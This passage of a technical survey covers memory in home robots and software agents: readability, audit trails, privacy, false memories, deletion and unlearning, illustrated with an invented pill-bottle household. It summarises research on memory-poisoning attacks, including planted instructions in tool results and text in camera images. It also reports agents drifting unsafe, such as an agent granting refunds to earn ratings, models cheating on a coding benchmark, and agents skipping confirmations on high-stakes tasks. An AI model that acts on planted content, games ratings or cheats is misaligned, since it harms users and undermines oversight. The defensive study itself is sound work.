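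- How will the robot behave tomorrow, given everything it has stored? Correcting the entry may not help if the robot still uses the skill.

With a readable store, a person can answer the first question by opening the files. The other two usually take experiments.

### What a person can read, find and change

| Form of memory | Can a person read it? | Can a person find every item about the pill bottle? | Can a person change one item? |
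|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Yes | Mostly, but a word search misses "white jar" | Yes, though other notes may repeat it |
| Knowledge graph | Yes | Yes, by following the bottle's edges, unless the software has created two vertices for one bottle | Yes, one edge at a time |
| Text stored with embeddings | The text, but not the numbers | Only by checking all the text, because a similarity search returns just the closest few entries | Yes, if the software also recomputes the embedding |
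| Latent memory tokens inside a VLA | No | No | Not one fact at a time |
| Trained weights | No | No | Only by more training or direct editing, which can disturb other knowledge |

An inspector needs the entire memory store, although the robot's planner works from search results. *MemAudit* (2026), a test for software agents, has a model reconstruct facts about a user either from the entire store or from the five entries that one search returns. In some cases, those five entries are not enough.

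Latent memory tokens are lists of numbers that a network computes and uses internally. *MemoryVLA* (2025) keeps a bank of them, some for visual detail and some for general meaning. *LaMem-VLA* (2026) condenses past experience into short-term and long-term tokens and inserts them among the network's inputs, next to the current image and instruction. In *Mem4Act* (2026), similar tokens directly influence the part of the network that generates movements. These systems were designed for long manipulation tasks, but if a robot saved such tokens between sessions, nobody could read its memory, because none of these systems stores what it remembers as sentences.

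Robots may be able to perform well with memory that people can read. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA its history as ordinary video with timestamps, and reports that this clearly outperformed retrieval, compression and recurrent memory built on the same underlying model. A person can watch the video, but it does not show which frames the network relied on.

Memory stored in a model's weights is the hardest to inspect. Ding and colleagues describe systems that put each new piece of learning into a small add-on module, which confines a bad update to that module. But none of the systems they reviewed in this group can trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse only that update.

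### Why readable entries do not make behaviour predictable

"Fetch my pills" and "I have a headache" may retrieve different entries from the same store, and so lead to different actions. If a store has 500 entries and each search returns five, there are about 255 billion possible sets of results. Most would never occur, but nobody can predict which ones will by reading the store.

Entries can also combine into a conclusion that none of them supports. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a software office assistant. One email set an employee's severance pay at £15,000, and another set a colleague's at £25,000. The assistant's memory merged the two figures into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. In the invented household, "the resident takes her pills after breakfast"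 and "the resident has finished breakfast" might lead the robot to offer a second dose, because nothing in the store records that she has already taken the first.

The planner's own explanation doesn't reliably show which entries affected its actions either. A model can act on an entry without mentioning it, or mention one that made no difference. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) therefore separately records whether an agent referred to an entry, whether the entry influenced an action, and whether the action helped. If the agent had already planned the action and then remarks that the entry confirms its plan, the entry counts only as referenced. An entry that points to the wrong place can still count as helpful if the agent uses what it finds there, for example by ruling out the kitchen after finding an empty shelf.

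The most readable entries may have the least influence on a robot's behaviour. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes experiments in which software agents' stored memories were altered to see whether their behaviour changed. The agents reliably depended on full records of past runs but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons. An inspector who reads only a robot's condensed lessons could therefore miss the full record it is following.

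### Finding the items behind an action

The most direct way to test whether an item affected a decision is to run the decision again without it. If the robot no longer drives to the kitchen, the item mattered. But suppose the invented store contains both Monday's sighting and a note that the pills belong on the kitchen shelf. The robot still drives to the kitchen if only one is removed, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Testing every combination would catch this, but ten retrieved items have 1,024 subsets. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the full comparison infeasible and estimates the effect of individual items from a small number of tests.

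Comparing past successes and failures would be cheaper, but ordinary logs may not contain the answer. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if the software always retrieves the same number of items, the outcomes cannot determine how much credit any item deserves. A simple case shows why. Suppose a robot always retrieves two of three entries, and each entry raises or lowers the success rate by a fixed amount. Two explanations fit the same invented log:

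| Entries retrieved | Success rate in the log | If the rate without memory is 50%, and A adds 20, B adds 10 and C adds 0 | If the rate without memory is 80%, and A adds 5, B subtracts 5 and C subtracts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 50 + 20 + 10 | 80 + 5 − 5 |
| A and C | 70% | 50 + 20 + 0 | 80 + 5 − 15 |
| B and C | 60% | 50 + 10 + 0 | 80 − 5 − 15 |

Entry B helps under one explanation and does harm under the other. Retrieving fewer entries on some occasions would show which explanation is correct, but more data of the same kind would not. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) similarly randomises which memories an agent receives. Randomising is reasonable in simulation, but in a home the robot would sometimes have to fetch medicine without a memory it needs.

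Replays also take a lot of computing. *HiMPO* (2026) checked its estimates of which memory updates mattered by blanking a software agent's memory, or restoring the previous version, and letting the agent continue. The first round alone took 7,992 replays of 2,000 runs. *MEMOIR* (2026) compared a quick method based on matching words with one that estimates what would have happened without an item. The second method took ten times as long (67 milliseconds against 6.7) and was only slightly better at indicating whether a search had found the right evidence (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.45).

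Changing an item, rather than removing it, can also be useful. *ReplayLens* (2026) alters one feature of an agent's recorded history, such as a score, a label or the position of an entry, to find out whether the decision depends on it.

A robot's software can replay a planning decision in this way if it has saved everything that was in the planner's context window. But once the new plan departs from the old one, the recorded camera images no longer show what the robot would have seen, so the rest of the test needs a simulator. Wang and Srivastava could replay 50 days without the sightings from the first illness because their households were simulated.

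### Provenance and audit trails in ECHO

An audit trail links each action to the stored items that informed it, and provenance links each item to its source. Software has to save these links as the robot stores items and acts on them. Ding and colleagues point out that otherwise an auditor can examine only the current contents of the store. Of the 435 works in their survey, 88 deal with auditing and 269 with retrieval.

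*ECHO* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed to track where each memory came from. A fast path permanently saves each event with its source, speaker and time. A slow path turns events into facts, each linked to the events it came from. This path can later revise a fact, but the system keeps the earlier version.

Like BetaMem, ECHO keeps separate times for each fact, here a valid time (when it held in the world) and a known time (when the system recorded it). Suppose the invented robot finds the bottle in the bedroom drawer on Thursday. An auditor could then ask:

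| Question | Valid time | Known time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the bottle now? | Thursday | Thursday | Bedroom drawer |
| Where did the robot's records place it on Wednesday evening? | Wednesday | Wednesday | Kitchen shelf |
| Where was it on Wednesday evening, as far as the robot knows now? | Wednesday | Thursday | Unknown, if the software ended the old fact at the last sighting |

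The second row matters most for explaining a mistake, because it shows what the robot had to go on when it acted.

In ECHO's design, a similarity search may find candidate facts, but the system treats a fact as current only if exactly one valid version exists. If no valid version exists, it should report that the evidence is missing. If several do, it should report the conflict or decline to answer.

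These rules would not have helped on Wednesday evening. The store held only one location for the bottle, the kitchen shelf, and the trail from that record back to Monday's camera image was complete and correct. But the bottle was in the bedroom. Qian and colleagues also distinguish between whether a record can be traced and whether it is true, and add that a system can cite a relevant record while drawing a conclusion the record does not support.

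Their latest results show a large gap between finding evidence and using it. The system retrieved at least one relevant source in its top ten for 98.04% of questions, but answered only 56.27% correctly. Mem0, the best of the four other systems compared, answered 51.74% correctly.

That comparison is weak evidence that ECHO is better. It comes from a spreadsheet with one row of totals per system and no count of questions. Qian and colleagues have not established that all five systems used the same model to write their answers. The test also gave the answering model a mix of original dialogue and summaries, although the design calls for original sources only. In an earlier test on 91 matched questions, ECHO got 38 right and Mem0 got 59.

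All of these tests measured retrieval and answers to questions. Qian and colleagues state that their results do not demonstrate safe physical action, which would need separate trials with a robot. ECHO accepts records from a robot's perception and has connections for the robot's actions, but nobody has yet shown that ECHO's audit trail would explain or prevent a bad action.

### Testing a robot whose memory keeps changing

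A manufacturer can test a robot with an empty memory before selling it. After six months in a home, the same model with the same software may plan differently, because its context window now contains memory entries added since the test. Robots of the same type in different homes will also have different memories, so a test passed by one is weak evidence of how another will behave.

One answer is to test with saved memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this with software agents. Simply counting unsafe responses over time would have been misleading. On the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose even for an agent without memory, because the emails themselves became more sensitive. The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory:

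1. They built a memory from the first part of a stream of emails, memos or forms, and saved a copy.
2. They gave the agent a fixed set of 40 requests, without letting it store anything from the test.
3. They gave the same model the same requests with no memory.
4. They counted a violation against the memory only if the agent was unsafe with it, safe without it, and had used unsafe content traceable to a retrieved entry.
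5. They repeated the test with a longer history, at intervals of 200 interactions.

The agents with memory did worse than those without, and generally got worse as the history grew. For a robot, the same test could end once the robot has produced a plan, before it moves. The test could run at night on the robot's own computer, which would avoid sending its memory of the household to the manufacturer.

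A test of this size would still miss uncommon failures. If a robot passes 40 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a resident who asks for her pills once a day would experience about two failures a month.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved entries before the agent responds. It caught 97% of violations in a simulated medical office and 98% in a simulated university office. Based on the published scores, roughly half of its warnings in the medical office were false alarms, as were about six in ten in the university office. A robot could respond to a warning by asking the resident to confirm, which would be a minor inconvenience if warnings were rare but irritating if they came several times a day.

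Researchers have so far tried replaying decisions with an item removed, as described above, on software agents and in simulated homes. This method can explain past failures but is less useful for finding future ones.

Retesting after large changes is the least developed option. LYRA does something similar after human corrections. Qian and colleagues propose replacing an old policy only if the new one improves quality by a set margin, does not increase the risk of unsupported answers and keeps the cost within a limit, but they have not tried this. A large change is also hard to define, because a single entry about whose pills are in the blue bottle could affect safety far more than a thousand new sightings of mugs. It would make more sense to retest whenever the robot gains a new skill, installs another robot's digest or changes an entry about medicine, whatever the size of the change.

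Robots are also harder to test than office software because the failures that matter most are physical. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that researchers cannot ethically or legally run systematic trials in which a robot may injure someone, and that simulators only partly reproduce real physics and human behaviour.

### When the wrong person reads the memory

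Making a robot's memory easier for the resident to inspect also makes it easier for an intruder to read. Li and colleagues report that researchers have extracted private data from agents' memories without access to the underlying model, and that connecting several agents can increase the leakage. Most of this evidence comes from software agents. A robot also risks recording too much, because current vision-language models are poor at recognising what is private in a room.

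Storing memories in an unreadable format does not solve this problem. Fan, Chen and colleagues, whose privacy proposal is described below, list a network's internal embeddings among the channels that may leak information. In an example similar to the pill bottle, they describe a robot that blurs every face but keeps planning logs showing frequent trips to fetch medication for tremors. A reader could infer Parkinson's disease from those logs.

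Li and colleagues' survey lists defences such as labelling each memory with its source, enforcing permissions, keeping memories in separate compartments and letting suspicious ones expire. In the invented household, separate compartments could keep the resident's prescriptions out of the planner's input when a visitor makes a request. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends storing as little as possible by default, in a form that people can review and revoke. This partly conflicts with auditing, which depends on keeping old records. Qian and colleagues warn against using auditability as a reason to keep sensitive material indefinitely.

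### SPINE's privacy levels

*Embodied AI Requires a Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPINE, a framework that sets rules for a robot according to how private its surroundings are. If any part of a task requires a stricter level, the whole robot switches to that level until the reason for it has passed.

| Level | Example | What the robot may keep |
|---|---|---|
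| Public | Park | Full logs, including sensor data |
| Internal | Office corridor | Logs without faces or other identifying features |
| Confidential | Private office | Encrypted logs, for the current session only |
| Restricted | Bathroom or bedroom | Nothing after the task ends |

Li and colleagues propose SPINE for the memory layer, but their experiments tested navigation with pixelated camera images and did not include a memory store. In simulated buildings that the navigation system had seen in training, moderate pixelation cut the success rate from 66% to 46%. Heavier pixelation lowered it only slightly more, to about 39%. In unfamiliar buildings, the success rate was higher with light pixelation (59%, up from 51%), which the paper does not explain. Fan and colleagues say that the strength of the pixelation does not fully measure privacy.

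A wheeled robot also drove through a four-metre-square test area marked out as rooms. It drove from the living room to the kitchen without restrictions, had to pixelate its images or lower its camera before entering the study, and was not allowed into the bedroom.

In that test, the kitchen was an internal zone and the bedroom a restricted one. If the invented household used the same levels and let the robot into the bedroom, the robot could keep Monday's sighting of the pill bottle on the kitchen shelf, but it would have to erase Thursday's sighting in the bedroom drawer as soon as it delivered the pills. On Friday, its memory would contain only the outdated location. A household could avoid this by making an exception, such as letting the robot keep the name of the drawer but no images of the room. SPINE does not describe how to make such exceptions.

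## False, harmful and planted memories

In the invented household, the entry "the blue bottle holds the resident's pills" might be false because the robot misread a label, because the software merged a correct note about the resident's medicine with a correct one about her daughter's, or because a visitor planted it. Researchers have measured all three kinds of failure, mostly in software agents. A few of the tests used simulated households.

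### Honest mistakes that persist

After a failed task, an agent may store a wrong explanation and act on it later. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied this in Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a short account of each failure and reads it before the next attempt. The study used old logs of GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, a text-only household environment. The agent wrote at least one account in 50 of the 134 tasks, and in 16 of those 50, at least half of the later accounts were near copies of earlier ones.

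None of the 121 accounts for those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its accounts were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent received the correct task description before every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each, so the false accounts had delayed success on both. The agent failed the other 14 even without memory. The paper is inconsistent about whether the agent had eventually solved those 14 with its memory, so they are weak evidence of whether the memory helped or hurt.

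In ALFWorld, the agent received feedback only on whether it had succeeded. In programming tasks, where a failed test shows what went wrong, 17% of cases were repetitive, compared with 32% in ALFWorld. The researchers therefore stopped asking the agent to diagnose its own failures in ALFWorld and used ordinary code to list the actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. The accounts then named the right object 86% of the time, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, always named the right object and solved two.

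A robot learns just as little from the record "Grasp failed". Storing the gripper's force readings and the last camera image would be safer than storing a guess such as "the bottle is too heavy".

Newer models still misuse correct records. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* analyses 400 failed episodes in which GPT-5.4-mini had the full history in its context window. In three of the four kinds of task, the model failed mainly because it acted against earlier evidence, for example by relying on an outdated location or ignoring a correction.

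False memories can also make a robot's plans less safe. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a planner that keeps a graph of the objects it has seen. Without the step that updates the graph after each action, some relations became wrong and the planner completed fewer tasks safely. A robot also needs to remember hazards it can no longer see, such as a hot stove, and when the planner deleted objects as soon as they left the camera's view, its rate of safe completion fell to that of a planner with no graph.

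### Safety that declines with harmless experience

A memory can cause harm even when every entry in it was harmless when it was saved. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call this temporal memory contamination. In one of their examples, an assistant in a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. A robot that stores notes on both the resident's pills and her daughter's could confuse them in the same way.

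In the two simulated offices, the share of test requests in which memory caused a violation reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old entries, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent ones. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. Shuffling the order of the history changed some results but did not remove the trend, so the main cause was probably the amount of stored content. These percentages describe a fixed set of test requests and do not estimate how often an office assistant would fail in ordinary use.

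The researchers also tested OpenClaw, the assistant from which PHILIA took its system of Markdown files. The agent had saved a note describing a routine that would expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers left this note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes around it. The agent became more likely to follow the unsafe routine, and the same happened with all seven combinations of model and platform. None of the agents flagged the problem.

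*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a home robot. Agents did harmless chores in a simulated household and stored lessons from them, without changing the model's weights. The researchers then gave the agents harmful household instructions and counted how many the agents carried out. As a control, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length.

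| Model | Harmful instructions carried out, no lessons | With extra text of the same length | With lessons from harmless chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

The control shows that the content of the lessons mattered more than the length of the prompt. The lessons describe how to get things done but not when to refuse. In a separate test with a fixed set of lessons, all seven models tested became less safe, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

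Part of the increase occurs because the agent becomes more capable rather than less cautious. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the lessons, the agent's response had counted as safe because it did not contain a usable plan. The outcome with lessons is still worse for the household, but a safety test that counts failed plans as refusals makes the agent without memory look more cautious than it is.

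The researchers also let agents store experience from harmful requests. Records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger decline in a coding agent that distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused did not result in working harmful code.

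The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In the invented household, the resident might thank the robot for bringing her evening pills early, and the robot might store early delivery as something that pleases her. A monthly safety test could miss such a change for weeks.

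When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) attributes similar failures to lost scope, meaning that an agent applies a memory outside the situation where it was formed. Users asked agents to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agents later also skipped it on high-stakes tasks. On one coding benchmark, stronger Claude models cheated more with memory, so better models alone may not solve the problem. The experiments covered mostly one model family and fairly short tasks. A robot told "don't ask me every time you tidy" would need to apply that instruction only to tidying, or it could weaken the confirmation step meant to protect the resident's medicine.

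### One planted item in many later tasks

Memory poisoning is the deliberate version of the same problem. An attacker gets false or harmful content into an agent's memory, where it can affect sessions in which the attacker plays no part. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot has ten relevant tasks a day and uses a false item in 30% of them. Over 14 days, it uses the item

0.3 × 10 × 14 = 42 times.

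If the household finds and removes the item after two days, the robot uses it only six times. Without cross-session memory, the false content would disappear at the end of the session in which the robot encountered it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how often this happens in software agents that handle office work, travel, banking and messaging. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks, and each task is its own session. Before a session, the agent retrieves items from memory, and afterward it writes to memory. In the main experiments, the researchers added an attacker's instruction to a single tool result in the first task session and did not interfere again. They then checked three things:

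- whether the memory stored any part of the instruction
- whether later sessions retrieved it
- whether the agent did what the attacker wanted in later tasks.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work. For the last column, the researchers tailored the planted text to each memory system.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tailored text |
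|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti (knowledge graph) | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored the instruction, so the systems differed mainly at retrieval and afterward. Graphiti keeps the full record of a session, but its search returns only facts about relations. In one banking run, it stored the planted text exactly, but the facts it returned did not include it. The agent still completed more of its ordinary tasks with Graphiti than with any other system. Graphiti also had the lowest share of affected tasks with three other models.

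When an agent acted on planted content, the record of that session sometimes included the content again, which added another copy to memory. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted content got at least some of it from these newer entries, even without tailoring. Removing the original entry would leave the copies in place.

A memory already full of harmless material offered some protection. Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, then ran sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta, which had the highest share in the last column of the table, now had no affected tasks. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. At 5.3%, the illustration above would give about seven uses in 14 days instead of 42.

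This result is compatible with the finding that agents become less safe as their memory grows, because the two concern different risks. In a larger memory, a planted item competes with more items for retrieval, but the agent also has more harmless items it could use in the wrong place.

### What each defence costs

Defences designed for a single session don't fully address this problem. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on two software agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and that existing defences against malicious instructions only partly protect against memory poisoning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts defences by the stage at which they act. The table applies four of those stages to the invented household.

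| Stage | Defence | Invented example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Check the source, or have a person approve the entry | Only the resident or her daughter can say whose pills are in a bottle | Someone's time, and the loss of correct information from other people |
| Storing | Keep the source, version and history of each entry | The entry shows that a visitor supplied it | More storage, and more private data to protect |
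| Retrieving | Discount untrusted sources and compare related entries | Two entries disagree about the blue bottle, so the robot uses neither | More computing, and the loss of some correct entries |
| Acting | Limit what a remembered item can trigger | The robot asks before handing over medicine | Delays and interruptions |

There is some experimental evidence for the drawback at retrieval. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence. The other drawbacks follow mostly from how the defences work. Approving every entry would be unmanageable when a robot records thousands of sightings a day, but reasonable for the few entries about medicine.

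Source labels help only if they survive consolidation, and summaries tend to omit them. One design in the survey avoids this by tying an item's authority to its authenticated origin, so a summary of a visitor's claim would still count as a visitor's claim. This works only if the software labels the origin correctly.

A robot could avoid every poisoned memory by never using its memory. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators also set a minimum score on tasks that need memory, higher than the agent could reach with its memory switched off. Evaluators would also report separately how many legitimate entries the system accepts and how many permitted reads succeed.

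### How far the results apply to robots

Neither MemoryDojo nor any of the studies of declining safety used a physical robot. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied-AI safety warns that a poisoned memory could make a robot repeat unsafe physical behaviour, but the three memory-poisoning attacks in its summary table all targeted language-model agents, although the tests of one included a driving agent. The percentages above are therefore poor predictions for a home robot, which has different tasks and often a different kind of memory.

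The same basic mechanism should apply when a robot's planner reads stored text the way a software agent does. PHILIA's Markdown files are an obvious case. A store that contains only object names, positions and times leaves less room for a planted instruction, but it can still contain a false location or the wrong name for a bottle.

Robots' cameras also record labels, screens and notes left on tables, which most office software never receives. Li and colleagues describe how a vision-language model can treat text in an image as a trusted instruction. A visitor with no access to a robot's software may therefore be able to influence what the robot stores.

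A robot's own actions can seem to confirm a false memory. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count maps, long-term memory and execution logs as part of what a robot knows about the world. They warn that a system can store the outcome of an attack as legitimate experience. If a robot brings the wrong pills and nobody complains, for example, its log may record a successful delivery.

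However, a robot can check some of its memories against the world, whereas an email assistant often has no independent way to check a user preference stored in its memory. If someone planted a false location, the robot would usually only waste a trip, as it would with an outdated location.

The memories a robot can best check by looking are usually the ones that do the least harm when they are wrong. A camera can show whether a bottle is on a shelf, and perhaps whose name is on the label, but not whether the label is on the right bottle, how many pills the resident should take, or whether she agreed that the robot need not ask. To check those memories, the robot would have to ask a person who knows before handing over the pills.

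## Deleting a memory and undoing its effects

Suppose the resident of the example household tells the robot to forget about her pills. The software deletes Monday's record of the bottle on the kitchen shelf. On Saturday the robot still drives to the kitchen when someone mentions pills, because other entries now contain the same information.

"Forget" can also mean several things, and the robot may do one when the household wanted another:

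| Operation | Reason for it | Invented example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to save space | The store is filling up | The camera frame of the shelf expires | Summaries based on the frame |
| Deletion on request | A person wants the information gone | The resident withdraws everything about her pills | Nothing about them, if it works |
| Correction | An entry is wrong | The bottle's location changes from shelf to drawer | Often the old version, as history |
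| Rollback | The memory contains errors that are hard to pick out | The household restores Monday night's copy | Only what the robot had stored by Monday night |
| Reversal of an action | The robot did something it should not have done | The robot takes the daughter's pills back to her room | Whatever no movement can reverse |

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes forgetting from deletion. Forgetting makes an item less detailed or less likely to come up in a search, while deletion changes what is still stored or recoverable. Expiry in H²-EMV is partly forgetting, since it leaves a placeholder with the first line of the old summary. ECHO keeps the earlier version of a corrected fact, which helps an auditor but not a resident who wanted the fact deleted.

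### What one sighting leaves behind

By Friday, the software could have derived all of the following items from Monday's sighting. If it deletes only the first record, all of them remain.

| Derived item | Invented content | What it can still do | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "I tidied the kitchen and saw the resident's pills" | Reveal that she takes medicine | Rewriting the summary without the record |
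| Graph edge | *pill bottle* – is on → *kitchen shelf* | Send the robot to the shelf | Deleting the edge |
| Guideline | "For the pills, go to the kitchen shelf" | Shape the next plan | Deleting or rewriting the guideline |
| Skill | A function that drives to the shelf and grasps the bottle | Run as written | Withdrawing the skill, then rebuilding it |
| Second robot's digest | "Find the pills" leads to the kitchen | Direct a robot that never saw the bottle | Installing a new file |
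| Weight change | A network trained on thirty trips to the shelf | Make the same trip likelier | Retraining, or an approximate substitute |

There may also be an embedding of the record, a backup from Monday night and an unfinished plan in the planner's context window.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested how much deleted information survives in summaries. They hid random codes in chat histories, had a language model extract the key facts into summaries, and then deleted the codes from the original conversations only. The agent could still reproduce a code from the summaries in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as when they deleted nothing. The rate fell to zero when they rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, deleted the affected summaries, or replaced the codes with a redaction mark. The deletion test used only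 50 histories, and an exact code is easier to search for than a sentence like "She takes something for her tremor", which a search for "pills" may miss.

Facts that can be inferred from a chain of other facts are especially hard to delete. In *MemCut* (2026), a deletion benchmark for software agents, they were the type most often recoverable after cleanup in 12 of 16 configurations. The supporting entries name the relevant people and firms but don't use the wording of the deletion request. In the invented household, the robot might have stored that the pills come from a certain clinic and, separately, that the clinic treats only Parkinson's disease. Deleting every entry that mentions pills would leave the second entry, which would reveal the diagnosis when combined with an old delivery note from the clinic.

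A harmful skill can also pass its effects on to skills derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its own work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more but not all of it.

### Making a deletion spread

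*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) divides the job into four steps: find the affected derived items, invalidate them, remove cached copies, and rebuild the store from material that the system may still use. In *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), Ding and colleagues describe a method that withdraws every derived item first and republishes only replacements that have passed a check. The order matters because the robot would then not follow the old guideline while a model was still rewriting the summaries, although it might be unable to fetch the pills for a while.

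Finding the affected items requires a dependency record, which lists the entries behind each derived item. It might link a summary to forty camera records, and a guideline to that summary. The software can follow these links from Monday's sighting to everything that came from it. Zep's service for software agents tracks skills this way. If someone deletes a run listed as evidence for a skill, the service hides the skill from search until it is repaired. Without such links, a model would have to guess which entries the sighting had influenced.

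Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, build the links into the encryption. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each memory with its own key. It computes a derived item's key from the keys of everything the language model saw when writing it:

k_summary = H(k_1, k_2, …, k_m, k_own)

Here k_1 to k_m are the keys of the m entries in the model's context window, k_own is an extra key for the summary itself, and H is a function that cannot be run without all of its inputs. If the software destroys the ability to compute k_1, the key for Monday's sighting, nobody can compute k_summary either. The summary and anything based on it then become unreadable everywhere, including in last night's backup, so the software doesn't have to find the copies.

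To test this, the researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and asked the system to forget them. They then searched for the secrets, playing an attacker who had every file and all the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when each entry had its own key, so that destroying a key protected only that entry. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

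The guarantee is expensive because it treats everything the model saw as a possible influence. If Monday's summary mentions only watering the plants, but the model had the pill sighting in front of it, deleting the sighting destroys the summary too. If a derived item depends on f original entries and someone deletes a random share p of all entries, the item survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

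With p = 1%, about 96% of derived memories survive when f = 4 (0.99⁴), and about 30% survive when f = 120 (0.99¹²⁰). The measured results followed the same pattern. Forgetting 1% of the conversation destroyed 3.8% of derived memories when the model worked from four turns at a time, and 73% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries.

This would be a serious problem for a robot that revises one set of notes every night, because each version depends on the one before. After a month, deleting one sighting from the first day would destroy all the notes. The robot could rebuild them with more calls to the model, but only if it had kept the other records. A robot that lets the details expire, as H²-EMV does, would have little to rebuild from. Writing small notes from a few records each seems the better design, and smaller windows also led to better answers in Ameur and colleagues'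 tests.

LinEra cannot retract anything that left the system in readable form before the request, such as a digest installed on a second robot. It also does not help if an undeleted record contains the same fact, and a home robot would often create such a record itself. If the bottle is still in the bedroom drawer on Saturday, the camera will capture it again and the software will store a new sighting. The software therefore also has to treat a request to forget the pills as a standing rule against recording them.

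### Deleted entries that stay on disk

Even an entry that the software has deleted may still be in the file. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, note that vector databases, which store embeddings, use soft deletion. The database marks an entry as deleted and leaves it out of search results, but the embedding stays in the file until compaction, a resource-intensive process that rewrites the file without the marked entries. Until then, a person who copies the file can still find the record, even though the robot no longer can.

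Ameur and colleagues point out that software can recover much of the original text from an embedding. They also inspected Mem0's code and found that deleting a memory in version 2.2.1 wrote the old text into a history table. This helps someone who deletes an entry by accident, but it doesn't satisfy a request for erasure.

For the invented household, a proper deletion would therefore have to include compaction and cover the history table and the backups. Many companies let old backups expire instead of editing them. In that case, the software needs a list of deletions to reapply whenever someone restores a backup.

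### Removing one person from trained weights

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained network behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. Retraining from scratch without the data is sure to work, but it takes too much computation to do after every request. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to show that they have worked.

Ding and colleagues cite two results from 2025 that explain some of the difficulty. Yu and colleagues showed that the outcome of unlearning depends on the order of the training stages. Matching a network retrained without the data would require the full training history, which few systems keep. Spohn and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could bring back a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. According to an earlier result in the same survey, a dishonest provider can also keep using the data and still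 pass a check for its removal.

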